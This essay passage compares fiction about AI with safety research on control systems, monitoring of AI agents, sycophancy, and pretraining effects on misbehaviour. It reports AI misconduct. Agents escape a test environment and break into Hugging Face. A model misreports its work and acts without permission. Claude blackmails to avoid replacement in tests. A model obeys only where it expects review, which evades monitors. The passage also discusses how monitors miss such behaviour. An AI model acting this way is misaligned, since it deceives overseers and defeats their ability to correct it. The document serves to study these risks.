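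These researchers have more in common with OpenBrain's safety team than with Sledge, since none of them built a machine alone or could stop one by leaving. In the phrases the press quoted, Coxon accuses the companies, while Sharma includes himself by using "our". Resigning lets a researcher speak freely, as it did for Hinton, but the company also loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

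### Missing switches and missing feedback

In several stories, the disaster seems to depend on one switch or one decision. Colossus has no off switch, Lawrence leaves the circuit breakers alone, and two members of OpenBrain's committee could have reversed the vote. Engineers who study accidents usually look for much earlier causes, but a reader of these stories might conclude that the remedy is a better switch or a braver person.

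*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, applies STAMP and STPA to AI. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method based on STAMP for working out in advance how control over the system might fail.

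A control system of this kind has four parts. A *controller* decides what to do, an *actuator* carries out the decision, the *controlled process* responds, and a *sensor* reports the result. In a heated greenhouse, the gardener is the controller, the valve on the heating pipe is the actuator, the warming of the greenhouse is the controlled process and the thermometer is the sensor. The gardener also has beliefs about how the greenhouse behaves, which engineers call her *process model*. If a new row of trees shades the far end, her process model may be out of date, and the plants there may freeze even though the valve works, the thermometer by the door is accurate and she responds to every reading.

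The controller can fail to act, act unnecessarily, act at the wrong time, or stop acting too soon or too late. Lawrence fails to act. OpenBrain's committee accepts a few quick fixes and goes back to normal before anyone has found the cause of the trouble.

The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary intelligence agency that has legal access to the chat groups of terrorism suspects. An AI agent reads the messages and flags signs of a planned bombing, and human officers act on the flags. Other staff supervise the agent by rereading samples of what it did and did not flag, comparing its flags with threats they hear about from other sources, and changing its instructions when they find mistakes. The agency wants to prevent a bomb from going off in a crowded place after the agent has missed the warning.

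The staff can take the agent offline whenever they like, but knowing when they should is difficult. If the agent fails to flag five threatening conversations in a year, and the staff reread a random 2% of the conversations it did not flag, the chance that they miss all five is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

The staff may also misunderstand what they find. In one of the paper's scenarios, the agent learns patterns that predict bomb plots better than the agency's list of suspicious terms, and begins to rely on them. The staff notice it has ignored some of the terms, assume it has got worse, and order it to go back to using the list. Their correction makes a missed bombing more likely, although everyone is trying to prevent one.

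In another scenario, developers have trained the agent to value privacy highly, so it holds back flags that would identify people. The staff do not know this and cannot allow for it. The agent might also predict which conversations the staff will reread and follow its instructions only in those. Rereading a much larger sample would then not reveal the problem. Calvin has the same trouble with Nestor 10, which behaves like the other robots whenever it knows what she is measuring.

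Control systems often decay for a long time before they fail. After a period without accidents, an organisation may relax its rules, though it may only have been lucky. It may also depend on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Eventually some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Leveson warns investigators against concentrating on that event, because an organisation that let its controls decay is likely to do so again. To find such weaknesses before they cause an accident, the paper recommends regular audits and a review whenever someone changes the system.

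By this standard, a stronger lock on Discovery's airlock would be a poor response to the deaths in *2001*, since the secrecy and HAL's control of the radio link would still endanger the next crew. Forster and Asimov are closer to the engineers' view than they seem when their stories are read as being about a missing switch, because both describe missing feedback. Vashti's complaints never reach anyone who can act on them, and the technicians at Hyper Base keep their observations to themselves.

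The paper covers only a simple control system in ordinary operation. It does not try to solve misalignment or settle whether the method could work for an AI far more capable than the people controlling it. Engineers have used STPA on organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know much more than she does. But an AI could act much faster than a workforce and deceive its overseers on a far larger scale, so success with companies is weak evidence that people could control a superintelligence.

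### When one off switch is not enough

Even a good off switch may be useless once an AI system has spread. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues for a range of responses that depend on how people lost control and how serious the situation is.

If control fails by accident, for example because many AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-offs set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. They work because the trouble usually stops when the systems can no longer affect one another.

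A system that deliberately resists control will adapt to whatever people do. Gruetzemacher proposes a planned escalation against such a system. People would first watch it more closely and isolate the parts they can reach. If that failed, they would shut down networks and cut off its computing power. As a last resort, they would shut down electricity and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid extinction. They would also have to destroy the threat before restoring anything, because a dormant copy on a forgotten device could start the crisis again.

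Leaders are more likely to order such a shutdown if they know people can survive it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power in advance. He thinks this would be politically easier than slowing AI development. Such preparation would have made the internet shutdown in Gwern's story less damaging to honest businesses.

Gruetzemacher counts heavy dependence on AI as another accidental way to lose control. A circuit breaker seems a poor remedy for it. When Forster's Machine finally stops, the shutdown kills most of the people who rely on it. They needed to be able to live without the Machine before anyone could safely stop it.

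### Two tests of oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI has a system that monitors the AI agents working inside the company for signs of misalignment. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in it. According to Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, the two had access to OpenAI's code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or evade it.

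METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public cannot easily judge how serious the gaps were, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Some secrecy is justified because a full list of weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

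In systems safety terms, the two researchers were testing a sensor. A company whose monitor has gaps may mistake a lack of alarms for good behaviour, just as the agency's staff may be reassured by a clean sample. Anthropic has this problem as well as OpenAI. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security and found new vulnerabilities, in an exercise METR published in March.

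The review covered OpenAI's system as of July 21, which the company was already expanding. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn from rewards, as well as its evaluations of those models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in with the new safeguards in place. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

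That result may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI already knew about the break-in when it tested the new safeguards. An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Also in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Journal's article, calls the decision a rare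 case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to go ahead with the model. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks by itself, and the company's annual developer conference was a day away. But OpenAI shelved it, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The decision may have been easier because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for the industry to slow down. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea.

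Oversight worked here. Staff looked for a fault, found it and had enough influence to stop the release, whereas OpenBrain's safety team is outvoted. But staff caught GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty because it showed up in tests, and a model that recognised the tests might have passed them.

Cancelling a release also protects only the public. According to Mint, many of the known security incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. A week before the cancellation, OpenAI said it had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. So the company can still use an off switch if someone notices the problem.

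In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including alignment training, sealed test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, but if all three depend on the same incomplete log, they may all miss the same one in ten.

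### Guardians and flatterers

The humanoids, Prime Intellect and the Machines that run Asimov's economy sincerely try to protect people, even if that means overruling them. A humanoid takes away Aurora's sweets, for example, for the sake of her health. Today's chatbots often have the opposite fault, which researchers call *sycophancy*. They agree with users too readily and tell them what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

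The closest match to a flattering chatbot in the older stories is the robot in Asimov's "Liar!", which lies to spare people's feelings. A chatbot can learn to flatter without any rule against hurting people, if its training rewards approval. Suppose a user describes 100 quarrels and is in the right in 60 of them. She gives a good rating to 90% of the answers that take her side and 50% of those that don't. An honest chatbot would get 54 good ratings for the quarrels where it agrees with her and 20 for the rest, for a total of 74. One that always took her side would get 90. If the developer trains the chatbot on her ratings alone, it will learn to flatter her.

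Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

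In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one where people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again.

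Sledge calls Williamson's humanoids wonderful only after they operate on his brain. The participants in these experiments came to prefer the worse adviser after it agreed with them a little. The effect was much milder and they could leave afterwards, though they had less reason to want to.

People also act on what chatbots tell them. In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues describe a British trial with 2,302 participants. Some of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and three-quarters of these later reported following its advice. The advice was rarely unsafe, but two to three weeks later their well-being had improved no more than that of participants who had chatted casually with the AI. The humanoids' total care is far more extreme, but the trial shows how readily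 people follow advice that brings them little measurable benefit.

Before he resigned, Sharma was the lead author of *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. He and his colleagues searched for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead someone to act against those values. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some cases, Claude wrote entire personal messages, which users seemed to send word for word. The researchers could usually see only the potential for harm, because they did not know what people did next.

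At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 severe cases daily, even though that rate is reassuring for a single user. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a company that looked only at ratings would count these conversations among its better ones.

The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

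In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Nearly 39% of the posts they classified concerned problems with self-regulation, including dependence, relapse and attempts to recover. One user described an addiction that had lasted about a year and ended in guilt and shame after a disturbing reply. People who join a forum about chatbot addiction are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common such problems are. Some of these people, however, recognise their dependence and try to end it, which hardly anyone in Forster's story does.

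Developers therefore have to avoid two opposite mistakes. If a model refuses to help with anything it considers bad for the user, it starts to behave like a humanoid. If it never disagrees, the user loses a check on her errors. Jain describes a similar balance for agents, which should stay within their instructions but not give up as soon as a task becomes difficult.

Companies also have a financial interest, because they earn more from users who keep coming back. Advertising, which Hitzig objected to in ChatGPT, gives them another reason to hold people's attention. The humanoids take people's property, but they don't earn advertising money by keeping Aurora talking.

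The GPT-4o update flattered users so crudely that many complained, which helped OpenAI see its mistake. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic answers, so they would have had little reason to complain.

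## How AI fiction affects readers and AI models

For more than a decade, researchers have tested the common assumption that films like *The Terminator* make the public afraid of AI, and they have mostly found small effects or none. In 2026, other researchers reported experiments on language models, whose training data include the same stories, and found some large effects.

### Killer robots and public opinion

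Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted by the polling company YouGov in 2013 and published in 2018. As they explain on the politics website Good Authority, they compared the phrase "killer robots" with more neutral wording. They also asked half the participants which science-fiction films and series they had seen before asking about the weapons, and the other half afterwards. Neither the wording nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. But with only about 500 people in each half, chance can produce a gap of six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

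People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the survey had just reminded them of it, but this held only for the keenest fans. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, Pintér (2026) adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* opposed the weapons more often than viewers of the hopeful *Star Trek*. The films may not be the cause, because people who already distrust military machines may choose to watch films about them. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear the public already had.

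Later surveys found mixed results about science fiction fans. Pintér describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans in which people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI. In another American survey, published in 2022, watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who often talked about technology supported it less.

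An experiment can separate the effect of a film from the tastes of its audience. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,936 American adults to see different sentences and pictures before giving their opinion of AI. Participants saw a sentence saying that AI could improve lives, one saying that it could "spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. They also saw either no picture or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots, or the villains of *The Terminator* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*.

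The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the gloomy one, a small difference (0.17 standard deviations). Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the virtual assistants. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the gloomy sentence and saw the film villains, though still slightly above neutral.

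Bingaman and colleagues tested a sentence and a picture, which are much weaker influences than a novel, and measured opinions immediately. Their experiment is good evidence that a picture of a Terminator beside a news article does little harm by itself, but poor evidence about people who grew up on such films.

### What people can imagine

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

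Respondents described bad futures easily, often using a film title as shorthand. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" The good futures they described were vague or modest, such as better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. Fifty of the 60 respondents mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One respondent said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

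Few of the students expected the films to come true. Most thought that the films exaggerated real problems and that the worst outcomes were one or two hundred years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. This is a serious drawback for anyone who uses *Colossus* to explain why an off switch matters. The students interviewed after ChatGPT appeared relied less on films and more on their own experience, so this influence may be weakening. The sample was small and left out science and engineering students, so the counts do not represent the public.

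Walton and Chiang fear that stories about uprisings distract people from the harm that AI and its owners already do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the nearest experimental test of this. According to DIZH, a research programme in Zurich, the study included three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who had read dramatic warnings about AI remained just as worried about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. These results are evidence against the idea that people can only worry about so much at once. But the warnings were not fiction, and the experiments measured concern rather than what newspapers print or parliaments debate, so Walton's complaint about writers' choice of subject still stands.

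Worry about AI may not lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot imagine themselves in the scenario. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups and want a message that mobilises people, which is different from finding out which risk is greatest.

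### From stories to governments

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for similar patterns in politics by comparing three manifestos: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's case for faster technology, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised people. They argue that each manifesto presents the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the remedy it recommends.

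They find the same way of thinking in government policy. A 2023 American executive order based its threshold for oversight on the amount of computation used in training, which treats bigger models as more dangerous. An order from the next administration described AI as a race for global leadership. In their view, such assumptions draw attention away from how people use a system and what goes wrong when they do.

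Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts, and they acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers. Officials might have chosen a computation threshold simply because computation is easy to measure. The three manifestos are not fiction either, though Andreessen uses fiction against his critics by associating their concerns with Frankenstein and the Terminator. Asimov used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" in much the same way.

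### How a model learns what an AI does

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Suppose the text contains 100 passages in which an engineer reaches for a computer's off switch, and the computer resists in 80 of them. A model that predicts well will assign a probability of about 80% to the computer resisting in the next such passage. At this stage, the model has only learned how such passages usually continue.

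Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant, and they tell it that it is an AI. It still has to produce a likely continuation, but the computer in the passage is now the model itself. The model will probably do what the later training rewarded in situations that training covered, but in other situations it may act like the computers in the passages. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, and it is roughly what happens to HQU in Gwern's story.

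### Training models on good and bad examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models from scratch on different sets of text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models have. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. They trained a second on web text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, written by other AI systems. In one set of these documents, AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well. Both sets included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film summaries.

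The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, taken from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor, as Agent-4 does, and can make that successor loyal either to the developers' principles or to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

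| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and it also helped in situations the documents had not covered. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the first set and had no effect on the second.

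A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the first model's 45% is close to guessing and may reflect confusion as much as a misaligned preference. The 9% is harder to explain as confusion, because a model needs a consistent preference to score so far from 50%.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to be helpful and safe assistants. The difference from pretraining persisted. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. But the model with added bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary text, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear representation of it. This reversal depended on timing, since bad examples added only near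 the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

The good examples lowered the models' scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points. They also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley and colleagues found when they trained a model on insecure code. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. They were too small to attempt such a task.

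### "Teaching Claude Why"

Anthropic has studied the question in much larger models, using its own blackmail tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, other training might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps where the model still behaved as it had learned to in pretraining.

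They think the third explanation is largely right. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model works alone with a company's email. They hypothesize that Claude treats the instructions as the beginning of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. Critics had already objected that the tests read like fiction. If the hypothesis is correct, that objection is less reassuring, because a model could also mistake a real situation for a story and send someone a threat.

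In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often under its own name too. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character "Claude".

The researchers then tried to change how the model expects AIs in general to behave. They generated 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories, about as much text as a hundred novels, in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. In a larger experiment, training on both stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

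Some of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these details matter, or whether any story about a kind, ethical AI would work as well.

In another experiment, they trained Claude on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training material was thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, with no examples of an AI being tempted. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples.

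### Is science fiction to blame?

In these experiments, good examples improved behaviour on the tests, but this does not show that science fiction caused the bad behaviour. A remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem. The advice about human dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour, even though it contained no stories about AI.

Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science-fiction stories, many of which show badly behaved AIs. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) describes Anthropic's opinion fairly but leaves out "most likely". The article also quotes Anthropic's broader phrase, "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which would cover news reports, forum arguments and research on AI risk as well as novels.

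Silicon Canals (2026), a technology news site, went further and reported that science fiction was the proven cause. On October 3 it corrected the article, explaining that the research had not isolated novels or online writers as the cause. The article had also overgeneralized the 96% blackmail rate, which came from one constructed scenario. Newer models' near-zero scores also need careful interpretation, because some of those models' training data may have included descriptions of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also trained on scenarios resembling the test.

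The case against fiction is reasonable but incomplete. The effect of the name suggests that Claude has learned how other AIs behave, but it doesn't show where Claude learned this. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained did choose better, but they had removed nearly all discussion of AI from its training data, including technical warnings. Their main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of Clarke's novels from the effect of the research papers that cite them.

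Claude may also have worked out for itself that blackmail would help it avoid replacement. In a typical example, the model reasons that it must serve American interests and could not do so once it was replaced. A capable planner might reach this argument from instrumental goals without having read stories about HAL. The model might equally have learned it from an essay on AI safety.

Kutasov and colleagues also have not fully excluded the other two explanations. They point out that further reinforcement learning made their models better behaved, which suggests that such training did not cause the misbehavior. But that experiment used only exercises meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about training that rewards success at coding and other hard tasks, the kind that corrupts Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

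A direct test would train two large models on the same text, but with fiction about dangerous AIs removed for one of them, and then compare how often each resorted to blackmail. This would be expensive, since even the small models that Tice and colleagues trained each needed about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip.

### Better characters or fewer warnings

Some people now want more stories about AI that go well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, has run contests for stories about a plausible, positive world in 2045. Its interest is partly practical. Emilia Javorsky of the institute said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Some of the Budapest students also wanted hopeful stories, to give people something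 to aim for. Others write for AI models, including a group called Hyperstition, which supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

The results support adding such stories to training data, but they are a poor reason to ask novelists to stop writing dark ones. A long novel of about 130,000 tokens is less than one part in three million of the text that even these small models learned from, so one writer's decision to avoid dark plots would have almost no effect. Famous stories have more influence because thousands of other people discuss them, but *The Terminator* is already widely discussed. Developers who want better examples can generate them in bulk.

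Discouraging warnings would also deprive people of ideas. If Asimov and Kokotajlo had kept quiet for fear of teaching machines bad habits, readers would not have "Little Lost Robot" or *AI 2027*. The same fear would apply to safety researchers' reports of what goes wrong in their experiments, which are harder to replace than a film.

Models may also need some knowledge of bad behaviour. Many of the helpful documents that Tice and colleagues used describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, which would make little sense to a model with no knowledge of such actions. They do see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored. That case applies to particular technical details and would not justify removing fiction such as *2001*.

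Choosing fictional AIs as good examples for AI models is hard. Banks's Minds are kind, but they run their society, and a model that took them as an example might conclude that a good AI should govern. Williamson's humanoids are devoted to human happiness, but they take away people's freedom in pursuit of it. The people who select the stories are also choosing which values to teach the model, and Tice and colleagues note that someone with bad aims could use the same method.

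HAL seems a much better example for a model in *2010*, where it sacrifices itself, than in *2001*. But it agrees to the sacrifice only after hearing the reason, and an operator may need to shut a system down before there is time to explain.
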